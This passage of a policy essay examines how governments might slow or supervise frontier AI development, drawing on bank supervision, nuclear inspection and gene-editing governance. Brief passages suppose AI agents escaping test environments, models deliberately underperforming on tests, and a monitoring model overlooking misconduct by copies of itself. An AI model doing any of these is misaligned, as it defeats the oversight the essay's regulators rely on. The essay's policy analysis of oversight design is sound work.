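- **Small models.** The limits cover only models above 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues think a newly trained model just below that size could already be better at research than the older, larger models that a wait of several months would allow. They would remove or revise the exemption.
- **Late checks.** Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divided their computing, but independent verification would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then the regulator would have no power to audit the figures.
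- **Flexible counting.** Each developer could choose how to measure its computing, and would naturally prefer the method that gave the smallest share for research.
- **Outsourcing.** A start-up could use a frontier developer's newest model for AI research without any wait, and the results might find their way back to the developer.

The attorney general could ask a court to order compliance. Fines could reach $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day. The bill leaves that percentage blank too.

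### From report to action

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Simple arithmetic shows how much this slowness matters.

Suppose a regulator gets a report every quarter. An event is equally likely on any day of the quarter, so by the end of the quarter it is on average 45 days old. If the report arrives at once, and officials need 30 days to review it and 30 more to decide what to do, they act after

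45 + 30 + 30 = 105 days.

The delay for an event on the first day of the quarter would be about 150 days. Actual delays may be even longer. The EU's requests for information became public on 14 October, and the Commission was still assessing the replies more than seven weeks later.

If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, they now improve as much on those tasks in 105 days as they used to in seven months. METR's assessments of two successive Anthropic models came 84 days apart, so an order about the first model might arrive three weeks after the assessment of the second.

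The delay also outlasts the proposed waiting period. If a developer finished training a dangerous model midway through a quarter, a 60-day wait would end 45 days before the regulator acted, a 90-day wait 15 days before, and Anthropic's 14-day wait 91 days before. Requiring a report on the day the model was ready would remove the first 45 days. The remaining 30 days for review and 30 for a decision would just fit into a 60-day wait. Amodei's first and fourth principles therefore work much better together than separately.

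| Arrangement | Average age of the information | Review | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly report | 45 days | 30 days | 30 days | 105 days |
| Monthly report | 15 days | 30 days | 30 days | 75 days |
| 24-hour incident report, ordinary procedure | 1 day | 30 days | 30 days | 61 days |
| 24-hour incident report, emergency procedure | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day | 3 days |

When risk builds up slowly, the interval between reports is the largest delay and probably the easiest to shorten. Monthly reports would save 30 days without requiring officials to work faster. A regulator can also allow for a steady trend by acting early. If a measure of danger doubled every six months, it would grow by about 49% in 105 days, so a regulator that wanted to act by the time the measure reached 100 would have to begin when the reports showed 67. If the measure doubled every three months, the regulator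 would have to begin at 45, when the case for acting would look much weaker.

In a sudden incident, almost all of the delay comes from review and decision. Even if the incident is reported within 24 hours, the ordinary procedure brings the total to 61 days. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered only 18 days of activity, so an order after 61 days would have come too late to stop it. The emergency orders in AB 1 are meant for this situation, but they would work only if officials were on call and had agreed beforehand what would justify a halt.

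A law could go further and require the developer to stop without waiting for an order when certain events occur, such as an agent leaving its test environment, and to resume only with the regulator's permission. A slow regulator would then delay the project instead of prolonging the danger. The developer would bear the cost of false alarms, so the list of triggers would have to be short and precise.

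### Can a law define what it limits?

Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, asks what a ban on recursive self-improvement would prohibit. AI is used to improve AI when an engineer has a coding agent tidy up a training program, and also when an agent runs a hundred experiments and picks the best. A narrow definition would miss important cases, and a broad one would cover almost all modern programming.

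SB 27 partly avoids the problem by limiting shares of computing and the date a model's parameters last changed, which are easier to observe. Someone must still decide whether a use of a model counts as frontier research, and even Lifland and colleagues find the bill's wording on this somewhat vague. AI Futures Project thinks auditors with access to a model's activity could learn to recognize frontier research. Auditors would probably get the clear cases right, and those account for most of the computing.

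A limit on progress itself is harder to write. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one commentator who sympathises with the idea but does not know how to measure the speed limit. A general index of test scores is one option, but companies could train for the tests or make a model underperform on them.

The regulator could also limit risk directly. In AI Futures Project's example, independent assessors estimate the chance that each company's work will lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government allows about 1% a month. With three companies, the total after 17 months would be

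1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 40%.

The group calls this enormously high, but its example assumes 75% if there is no limit. A risk limit depends heavily on the assessors' judgement, so a government could also use it to punish a company it disliked. A compute cap is cruder but treats every large company alike.

### Who gains from a limit?

The reply to the charge of regulatory capture is the same for SB 27 as for AB 1. The bill directly burdens only the leading companies, because nobody else spends $1 billion a year on frontier research. A smaller competitor could use as much of its computing for research as it liked.

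The effect is less even among the large companies. A 30% cap leaves a company with a million chips 300,000 for research, while one with 200,000 chips gets 60,000. A company with many customers can earn money from the rest of its chips, but one that mainly does research may have to leave some idle. A newcomer might also hesitate to grow past the $1 billion line. An absolute cap on research computing would avoid giving bigger companies a higher limit, but it would take away much more from the biggest ones, and they would fight it harder.

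Antitrust law is another reason for government to set a limit. Amodei points out that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without official support. If competitors privately agreed to slow down, customers could reasonably suspect a cartel.

### Would rivals take the lead?

Amodei thinks the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. In the simple model above, a 60-day wait adds 30 days to each generation if the newest model doubles research speed. After six generations, the delay would total 180 days, which could use up the whole lead.

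That calculation assumes that Chinese developers would continue at the same speed. AI Futures Project argues that they would slow down too, because they learn from American models through distillation and theft, and would have weaker models to learn from. This is plausible for developers who mostly copy, but less so for those making their own discoveries, and nobody knows the proportions. Amodei would also keep export controls on chips to protect the American lead. A short slowdown could begin without an agreement between the two countries, but a long one would need an agreement that both could verify.

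### Who should write the rules?

Karpf argues that companies should not design their own regulation, however sincere their leaders are. Bank supervisors can do their job because the law puts them there and the bank fears large fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned large fees from Enron and failed to stop the fraud there. Karpf also says that Amodei has consistently favoured rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as a requirement that everyone adopt tests Anthropic already uses.

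Amodei's November plan would help the government stop a project in time by letting it block Anthropic's own training runs. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports Amodei's warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. But Anthropic's staff have also drafted legislative language, after some congressional offices asked for it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). Amodei had not read the text and said the team had gone beyond its task.

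A confidential Anthropic proposal obtained by Politico would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, but AB 1 would lower the threshold for deaths and injuries. Lorica thinks regulators need the companies' technical advice but the companies should not write the rules. Congress could get most of the benefit of that advice by taking it in public, where competitors and critics could check it.

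### Is slowing down enough?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour doesn't help if the edge is just ahead, so the driver has to stop. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would total 84 days, and a 90-day wait for each would total about a year and a half. The actual delay would be shorter in either case because research would continue during the waits.

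Legislators and nonprofits are trying to force a stop. SB 11, another of the Californian bills, would impose a moratorium, according to Mowshowitz. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) says the moratorium proposed that day would be temporary and apply to self-improving AI. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new department to regulate the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court in November to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings, according to Claims Journal. Their suit needs no new statute, but a judge would have to decide whether to block that development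 under a law meant for ordinary commerce.

A halt is easier to check than a slowdown. AI Futures Project suggests that the government could require companies to use all their computing for customers. Finding a single training run would then prove a violation, and nobody would have to argue about percentages. For this reason, the group puts a temporary pause first in its sequence of options, as a stopgap while the government prepares something better.

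The best argument against a halt is that extra time is valuable only if researchers use it well, and that they learn most from the newest models. A long halt would leave them studying systems less and less like those other countries were building. But if a regulator can't tell how close the danger is, slowing development may only postpone it. A pace limit is therefore much safer if the same regulator can order a halt at short notice, as AB 1 would allow.

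### The federal law that would override the states

Congress may take these choices away from California. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft with support from both parties, would create a federal framework and, for three years from enactment, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek notes that nobody has formally introduced the draft, and that its current wording might clash with parts of the new Californian bills. General laws on liability or unfair business practices would probably survive, since they don't specifically regulate AI development.

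Senate negotiators have discussed a draft bill that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would at least replace the states' powers with a stronger federal power. A federal regulator could also cover a company that left California, and would be better placed to judge how slowing down would affect national security.

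The main problem with a three-year override is its timing. If Congress passed one on 1 July 2027, SB 27's cap might operate for three months and then lapse until the middle of 2030. One of the forecasters behind Lifland and colleagues' analysis gives a median date of May 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, and the others expect it later that year. Most people would consider these dates early, but even if they are two years too early, the states would have no say at the critical time, and a federal regulator might still be hiring staff.

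Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and says that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points and would let federal law override state law on matters such as deepfakes and content labels, but not on frontier development. A federal minimum would not give companies the single national rule they want, but it would let a state close a gap in federal law without waiting for Congress.

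Democrats, who have called for legislation, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill. California's legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). That leaves it less than three months to pass SB 27 before the proposed limits are due to begin.

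## Staffing the regulator and keeping it independent

Any government that gets powers to slow or stop AI projects will need people who can use them. American regulators have kept staff continuously monitoring individual banks and nuclear plants for decades. Similar teams for the leading AI developers might cost $18 million to $48 million a year, which is very little for this industry. It would be harder to find qualified people and to make sure they act on what they see, since bank supervisors have often failed to act.

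### Inside a bank supervision team

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, supervises financial companies. In early 2016 it supervised 12 of the 16 companies that the Federal Reserve considered most important to the financial system. Each company had its own team. In 2014 these teams ranged from 8 to 21 people and averaged 12, plus about nine specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash.

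A senior officer leads the team and deals with the bank's chief executive and board. Other members meet the finance chief, the heads of the main businesses and the internal auditors. In 2014 the teams spent about 60% of their time on routine monitoring and other everyday work. They read the reports that the bank's own managers receive, some of them daily, and can demand any others. They can't study all of this in detail, so they look mainly for changes. They often put the same question to several people, because inconsistent answers may point to a problem.

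If something looks wrong, the team can investigate informally or open a formal examination, which has a written scope, tests of individual transactions and a final report. Supervisors often prefer the informal route because it is quicker and can lead to the same penalties, from a private comment to a public order to stop a practice.

The bank is still responsible for managing its own risks, and supervisors check that it does this well. Conti-Brown and Vanatta, who wrote a history of American bank supervision, describe this as shared risk management, in which the bank handles the everyday risks and the government inevitably bears whatever risk is left over.

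Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, explains that the federal deposit insurer could originally punish unsafe banking only by ending a bank's insurance, which was too drastic to use easily for a modest fault. In 1966 Congress added orders to stop unsafe practices, and in 1978 it added fines. An AI regulator would also need powers between a small fine and a complete halt, or it might let most problems pass.

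### Inspectors at nuclear plants

Nuclear supervision depends more on having inspectors on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two resident inspectors at each operating plant, whom it calls its "essential eyes and ears". They work from offices at the plant, watch tests and repairs, and check the company's records. "We have found stuff the plants did not find," an NRC employee told CNN, adding that some of it was significant for safety. The United States has 54 nuclear plants, so the programme needs more than 100 resident inspectors.

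Resident inspectors are staying, but they and their colleagues will do less inspecting. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that in 2025 the NRC began telling inspectors to check the minimum number of samples for each procedure, instead of aiming for a number between the minimum and the maximum. In March 2026 the NRC voted for further changes. Combined with the earlier changes and some proposed for security, these would cut routine inspection hours by 38%. The agency's reasons included 25 years of improving performance and a presidential order.

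The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects to the decision to phase out the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own simulated terrorist attacks, which test each plant's guards every three years. It blames growing interference by the Trump administration. A long safety record is a fair reason to inspect less, at least where inspectors were finding very little. AI developers have no such record, so a regulator would have much less reason to cut inspections after a few years without serious problems.

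### Do the same reasons apply to AI?

Wills thinks supervision suits industries in which companies know more than the government and the technology keeps changing. Many industries fit that description, but few have permanent supervisory teams because they are expensive. Five features of banking and nuclear power help to justify the expense: companies can get round fixed rules, outsiders struggle to understand the companies, danger can grow quickly, a failure can do enormous damage, and there are few companies to watch. These features don't prove that permanent teams were the best choice, even in those industries. Nuclear accidents frighten people more than many deadlier hazards, which may explain some of the regulatory attention.

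Getting around rules is a familiar problem in banking. An early international standard required banks to hold capital against a promise to lend only if the promise lasted more than a year. Tarullo reports that many credit lines were then set to last just under a year. A supervisor inside the bank could see this happening. Compute thresholds give AI developers similar opportunities, and SB 27 would let developers choose how to count their compute.

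AI companies are hard to understand from outside, but supervision may help less with this than it does in banking. A bank usually knows, or can find out, whom it has lent money to and on what terms, but AI developers don't fully understand their own models. They therefore can't answer some of a supervisor's questions, however much access they give. Their risk management is also harder to check because they don't agree on what good risk management looks like.

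Danger can grow quickly in both banking and AI development. A bank can move money into a risky new business within weeks, and a developer can give its agents access to new systems in an afternoon. This speed is a good argument against annual inspections, but a weaker one for bank-style supervision, because a team that watches every day may still take months to act.

The damage from banking crises is well documented, whereas the worst AI disasters are still hypothetical. But supervision can be worth the money even if it only prevents smaller ones. A programme costing $48 million a year would pay for itself if, about once every 21 years, it prevented an incident causing $1 billion of damage, the threshold in California's SB 53.

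The small number of companies is the condition most likely to change. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If dangerous abilities become cheap to reproduce, a regulator might have to watch 30 or more companies, and would probably give full teams only to the most advanced.

Banks also depend on the state in a way that AI developers do not. A bank needs a licence and deposit insurance, and may need emergency loans from the central bank, so it has strong reasons to cooperate with its supervisor. Even if AI meets the three conditions set out in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, a government would first have to create similar leverage by law.

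### When supervisors did not act

In January 2006, American bank regulators proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property. Banks objected, and so did members of Congress from both parties, who said it would harm economic growth. Within a few years more than 500 banks had failed, many after heavy losses on such loans. Tarullo quotes a senior examiner who explained that during a boom, to "tell people to stop lending is hard to do". Poor supervision was not the main cause of the 2008 crisis, which is usually blamed more on weak rules and the banks' own mistakes, but supervisors were supposed to notice when the rules no longer worked.

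After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve reorganised its supervision and hired more staff. Silicon Valley Bank still collapsed in March 2023, and Tarullo calls it an almost textbook case for close scrutiny.

The bank served start-ups and technology companies, and had quadrupled in size within a few years. Uninsured deposits made up 94% of its total, compared with about 45% across the industry, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and in 2022 rates rose very fast. The bank gave up its protection against such a rise, and for most of its last year it had no chief risk officer. But its reported capital stayed well above the legal minimum, because the rules let a bank of its size leave out losses on bonds it had not sold.

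The bank's supervisors seem to have missed the danger from interest rates altogether. They were reassured by the bonds' high credit quality, although even a bond that is sure to be repaid can lose much of its market value when rates rise. They noticed problems with how the bank managed its cash, but were slow to issue warnings or lower its ratings. In July 2022 the bank failed to meet a new requirement to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to last 30 days, and supervisors took no action. When its own risk models gave bad results, the bank changed the models' assumptions, and Tarullo says it is hard to imagine a clearer warning.

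On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after.

The supervisors had far more access to SVB than anyone has had to an AI developer, along with legal powers and months of warning. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found signs that its leaders had made it harder for staff to start formal action. Tarullo thinks ordinary career incentives explain much of the remaining reluctance to act. A supervisor who raises a new concern risks an immediate rebuff from senior officials, and may also lose authority with the bank if it hears about the rebuff. Since the bank will probably not fail soon, and may never fail, it is safer for the supervisor to work through the agency's list of priorities, which by definition leaves out problems nobody has thought of. Lists can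 also make supervisors too strict about small matters, because a formal notice about a trivial fault shows that they are doing their job.

Outsiders rarely correct bank supervisors who are too lenient, because the public usually finds out only after a collapse. A bank that thinks its supervisors are too harsh can complain to their superiors or to Congress.

An AI supervisor would face the same incentives with even less certain evidence. In the earlier example, halting a run on 100,000 chips for 30 days could cost the developer about $144 million, and two out of three alarms might be false. A junior official would need considerable courage to recommend a halt. The agency could decide in advance which events justify one, so that the official would only have to report that such an event had happened.

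Bank supervision has a better record than these cases suggest, because official reports cover the banks that failed. Tarullo reviews studies that use larger samples of banks and concludes that supervision has, on the whole, made banking safer. At least one study found that on-site examinations made supervision more effective. Another found that examiners become more permissive during expansions and stricter after periods of stress. AI companies are now in an enormous boom, so their examiners may also tend to be permissive.

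### What the teams would cost

With its risk specialists, a New York Fed team for a very large firm had about 20 people in 2014. Suppose an AI regulator assigned 15 to 20 people to each of three to six developers, at an assumed cost of $400,000 a year each, including equipment and security. The range would be

3 × 15 × $400,000 = $18 million a year

to

6 × 20 × $400,000 = $48 million a year.

The table shows how the cost would change with higher pay or many more developers.

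| | 3 developers, 15 staff each | 6 developers, 20 staff each | 30 developers, 15 staff each |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45 | 120 | 450 |
| Cost at $400,000 each | $18 million | $48 million | $180 million |
| Cost at $1 million each | $45 million | $120 million | $450 million |

These figures leave out lawyers, managers and analysts who compare companies. The New York Fed had about 675 supervisory staff at the end of 2014, and the equivalent of about 240 of them worked on the largest firms. At the same ratio, an agency with 45 to 120 people on the developers' teams would have roughly 125 to 340 staff in total and cost $50 million to $135 million a year. These estimates are probably too high, because many of the other staff in New York supervised smaller firms.

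Developers could easily pay for the regulator's staff. A 20-person team would cost $8 million a year, less than the price of two days of computing on 100,000 rented chips at the rate used earlier. Tarullo notes that the three federal bank regulators fund themselves, so Congress can't use the annual budget to control them. A levy on AI developers would similarly protect their regulator from a hostile budget committee. The law should set the levy, because otherwise companies might bargain over it.

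### The agencies that exist now

No existing agency does this job for AI, and the legal powers and technical skills it requires are mostly held by different organizations. The EU AI Office has the powers but gets some of its technical help from METR. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have experienced evaluators, but neither has the regulatory powers of a bank supervisor. California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) has extensive expertise in disasters, but mainly in fires, floods and earthquakes.

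According to Khan, the draft Great American AI Act implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. At $400,000 per person, that would pay for 250 people if the agency bought nothing else. This would be more than enough for the teams assigned to developers alone, but under the framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026, which Khan examines, CAISI would also set standards, certify private assessors, work with other governments and invent ways to measure recursive self-improvement. It would need the same few experts for all of these tasks, and it would also need secure facilities for classified work.

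Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release, but a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. A shortage of staff would therefore weaken the requirement. Khan suggests a limited extension instead, which would give the agency more time without letting it delay a model indefinitely.

The one-hour reports in California's AB 1 could arrive at any time of day, so OES would need someone on duty around the clock. Covering one desk takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and at least five to allow for holidays. If OES wanted each shift to include both a technical expert and an official who could sign an order, it would need about ten people, in addition to the staff for ordinary weekday supervision.

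### Where the experts would come from

The New York Fed can train bank examiners over several years, but an AI regulator would need experienced people at once, and most of them work for the companies it would regulate. Wills suggests that governments can offer a chance to serve the public and make important decisions, even when they can't match the companies' salaries. This will attract some good people. Khan points out that special hiring rules, like those the government used for its semiconductor programme, speed up recruitment but don't close the pay gap.

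A weak supervisory team can do harm by giving false reassurance. After Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation reviewed its own supervision of the bank. It found that it had struggled to fill the team and that the staff it had lacked the right experience for a bank changing so quickly. Most AI developers have changed much faster than Signature did.

A government could hire outside firms to fill the gap. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) proposes that the government do the main examination itself and accredit private verifiers to help. The government would eventually assign a verifier to each developer for each type of risk, and could order a special examination when it had cause for concern. This is better than letting companies choose all their own auditors. Khan questions whether the government needs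 private assessors at all while there are so few developers, since creating a new profession may take longer than doing the work directly. That is a good argument against using them for routine work, but the government would probably still have to borrow people with rare skills, such as the ability to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon.

### Capture by money and by outlook

Regulatory capture can happen in two main ways. A supervisor may go easy on a company in the hope of getting a well-paid job there, or may come to see things the way the company's staff do after spending every day with them, without any thought of personal gain.

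The evidence that supervisors go easy on companies that might hire them is weaker than many people assume. Tarullo cites a 2014 study by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, who concluded that banks hired more supervisors when rules became stricter because they needed people who understood the rules, not to reward leniency. Tarullo adds that a bank would sensibly want to hire its most rigorous supervisors. This is only partly reassuring for AI, where the pay gap may be much larger and a regulator's staff may still own shares in an AI company they used to work for. A regulator could at least require them to sell those shares.

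A shared outlook is harder to measure and may matter more in AI. The experts come from a small community where many people have worked together, and METR has acknowledged its staff's social ties to AI companies. Many people in that community are very worried about AI, so a shared outlook would not always make supervisors lenient, but it could lead them all to worry about the same things.

Khan describes a less visible kind of regulatory capture, in which companies influence the standards. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its tests for recursive self-improvement with the developers and rely partly on measurements they supplied. Whoever shapes those tests largely decides what counts as dangerous, regardless of how the law defines it. Because the agency needs the companies' knowledge, Khan would keep them involved but publish the methods, have independent experts check those methods,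 and let the public agency decide the final wording of the standards.

### Do the remedies work?

Bank regulators have tried several remedies, and most would be easy to copy.

The Federal Reserve rotates its supervisors, limiting them to five years with one firm unless it grants an extension. Eisenbach and colleagues found that the senior supervisory officers for the largest firms in New York had stayed only 2.3 years on average. Rotation brings in a new perspective but loses knowledge of the firm, and a new AI supervisor might take months to learn a developer's systems. With only a few companies to rotate among, supervisors would also move to each new company knowing a competitor's secrets.

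The New York Fed's supervisory teams used to work mostly in the banks' offices. The share of hours they spent there fell from about 90% to 55% in 2014, and the Fed then began moving them out permanently, partly to make them more independent. The study that favoured on-site examinations suggests that moving them out may have a drawback. AI supervisors could be based at the regulator and visit the company to examine models or sensitive files.

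**Cooling-off periods.** A supervisor who must wait a year or two before joining a supervised company has less reason to please it. But the rule also makes the job less attractive to the people the regulator most needs. If Lucca and colleagues are right about why banks hire supervisors, a long wait may badly hurt recruitment while solving a fairly small problem.

**Cross-firm reviews**, in which one team examines the same issue at every company, can reveal which company is out of line. SVB's uninsured deposits and bond holdings were both about twice the usual share, so a simple comparison would have made it stand out. Such reviews look especially useful for AI, where nobody knows the right level of risk but a regulator can still ask why one developer's agents escape their restrictions five times as often as another's. The regulator would have to make sure that the companies counted escapes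 in the same way.

**Overlapping agencies.** A company finds it harder to capture two regulators than one. But Silicon Valley Bank had both a federal and a California supervisor, and neither prevented its collapse. Two agencies may each assume the other is dealing with a problem. Overlap is more useful when one agency is under political pressure and the other isn't, and a federal law overriding the states would remove that protection.

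None of these measures has much direct evidence behind it, because supervisors don't admit to being captured and successful ones leave little trace. The measures also do little to reduce the fear of raising an unwelcome concern. Tarullo thinks a clear procedure would help a little with that fear. When staff asked to take stronger action, named officials would have to answer by a deadline, and the record would show who had refused. AI supervisors could adopt this procedure from their first day, and it would take very few resources.

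### Independence from politicians

Even a regulator free of industry influence may have to obey a president who wants the industry left alone. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped the president from dismissing Federal Trade Commission leaders without good cause. Tarullo expects the ruling to cover two of the three federal bank regulators, but probably not the Federal Reserve, because of its historical role in monetary policy. Congress might therefore find it very difficult to create an AI regulator whose leaders the president could not dismiss at will.

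Bank supervision has already changed under political pressure. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervisory staff by 30%, and in April 2026 its leaders began requiring specific approval for any cross-firm review. Supervisors must now concentrate on material financial risks and pay less attention to how banks manage risk. Tarullo accepts that some of the old demands were excessive, but he considers the new approach badly misguided. Officials can relax supervision this way without changing any published rules, so outsiders may not notice for years.

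An AI regulator would be even more exposed, because it would rely more on discretion and less on fixed rules. The law could require it to keep a minimum number of examiners at each large developer, and to report to Congress how many inspections it did and how many serious concerns its leaders rejected. A determined president could get around these requirements too, but people would be more likely to notice.

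### Could AI do part of the work?

Tarullo thinks AI may be the best hope for fixing bank supervision. An agency would train its own model on the banks' reports, confidential supervisory files and market data, and use it to look for anomalies. Human supervisors would have to investigate each warning and record their decision. The model would save them reading time, and it could also flag problems that they might avoid raising to protect their careers.

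S&P Global's *Closing the Gap* finds that financial supervisors are generally at an early stage of using AI in their own work. Old computer systems, a shortage of skills and the need to show that their AI is trustworthy have slowed them down.

The regulator could use AI models to compare a developer's reports from week to week, check them against its logs, and find similar incidents at other companies. METR's experience with OpenAI's transcripts shows that this help is necessary but can be unreliable. Running an open-weight model on its own computers would let the regulator avoid sending one company's secrets to another. A model might also overlook misconduct by copies of itself, so the regulator could use two models from different developers and have people check a random sample of what both classified as harmless.

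A model used by Federal Reserve staff in Washington had already pointed to a possible shortage of cash at SVB, but nobody followed it up, so better warnings would not have been enough.

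## Relying on professional norms, as human gene editing does

Government supervisors will miss things no matter how many there are, so some control has to come from what researchers and companies consider acceptable. Scientists have mostly avoided heritable gene editing, for example, even though the basic tools are widely available. But in 2018 a researcher in China broke that norm, and about 60 people outside the project knew or suspected what he was doing beforehand. AI developers' norms are newer and vaguer, and companies have much more to gain by breaking them.

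### Treating a patient or changing descendants

CRISPR is a tool for changing DNA at a chosen place. In its original form, a guide molecule leads a protein to a matching stretch of DNA, the protein cuts both strands, and the cell repairs the cut. Scientists often supply a template, hoping the cell will copy it. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that the protein may cut in the wrong place, the repair may add or delete code, and occasionally a whole chromosome goes missing. Two newer methods, base editing and prime editing, rewrite DNA without cutting both strands, which reduces such mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. A June 2026 news item from ISCT, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, reports that base editing in human embryos fixes some mutations and creates others.

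Doctors already treat patients by editing genes in blood or liver cells, for example, but not in eggs or sperm. A mistake can kill the patient but almost certainly won't affect the patient's children. The children don't inherit the benefit either, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out, since a treated patient can still pass on the original mutation.

Editing an embryo can change every cell in the future person, including the eggs or sperm, so the changes can be passed on to later generations. The results are also hard to check, because CRISPR often edits only some of an embryo's cells and a clinic can safely remove only a few for testing. If 10% of the cells carry a harmful edit and the clinic tests five at random, the chance that all five look normal is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

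### Two ways to regulate gene editing

Gene-editing treatments for patients are regulated through the same system as other medicines. In the United States, a company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it treats anyone, and the FDA has 30 days to object. The company must quickly report unexpected deaths, and the FDA can halt the trial at any time. Monitoring continues long after the treatment. *Build-A-Baby*, published in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, mentions a trial in which doctors will follow participants for 15 years under FDA guidelines.

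This is continuous monitoring of a product, and an AI regulator would want all these powers, but it would find the follow-up harder. A gene therapy doesn't change after the patient receives it, so 15 years of records all concern the same product, whereas an AI developer may replace its model within months.

For heritable editing, the follow-up would have to include grandchildren who never agreed to take part. Most governments with rules on heritable editing try to prevent it instead. For about a decade, the US Congress has included a provision of roughly 100 words in its annual spending bills that stops the FDA from considering any trial with edited embryos. A trial needs the FDA's permission, so the provision works as a ban, but it would lapse if Congress left it out one year. Another provision bars federal money for research on human embryos.

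Private bodies add their own barriers. The Broad Institute, which licenses several CRISPR technologies, told Undark that its written licences prohibit using them to modify the human germline (eggs, sperm and embryos). Journals can refuse to publish the results of such work, and universities can dismiss researchers who do it.

Japan has made its rules much stricter. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* reports that a July 2026 law allows up to ten years in prison for implanting an edited embryo. Laboratory research remains legal, but scientists must submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days before starting, and the government can order changes or a halt. South Africa is still deciding its rules. According to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), a national ethics council withdrew its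 guidance on heritable editing in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected, and a wider consultation began in October 2026.

### The He Jiankui case

In December 2015, the organisers of the first international summit on human gene editing said it would be "irresponsible" to use edited embryos for a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge helped write this statement and its successors, and describe them in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*.

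The message soon became less clear. In early 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague". That January He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, told a meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be extremely irresponsible. Five weeks later he asked a hospital ethics committee for permission to create gene-edited people.

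*The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (Cohen, 2019) describes in detail what followed. Eight couples enrolled, and in each the husband had HIV controlled by drugs. The plan was to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect cells, so that the children would resist the virus. A standard laboratory method already kept the fathers from infecting their children, so the editing treated no disease. The application had seven signatures from the ethics committee, but the hospital later said it suspected forgery and that the committee had never met about the application.

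Ryan Ferrell, a publicist who worked for He Jiankui, later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected something about it. Some objected strongly. Matthew Porteus of Stanford University, who had helped write the National Academies report, spent at least half an hour explaining why the experiment was wrong and assumed he had stopped it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, warned that it risked the child's health, and when he heard about a pregnancy he asked not to be "kept in the loop". Stephen Quake, another Stanford scientist, had advised against the project but responded to the same news with "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"

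Michael Deem of Rice University, once He Jiankui's doctoral adviser, attended a meeting where couples considered whether to consent to the trial. In *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, Williams cites a later report that Deem regularly received data from the trial, but Deem denies this.

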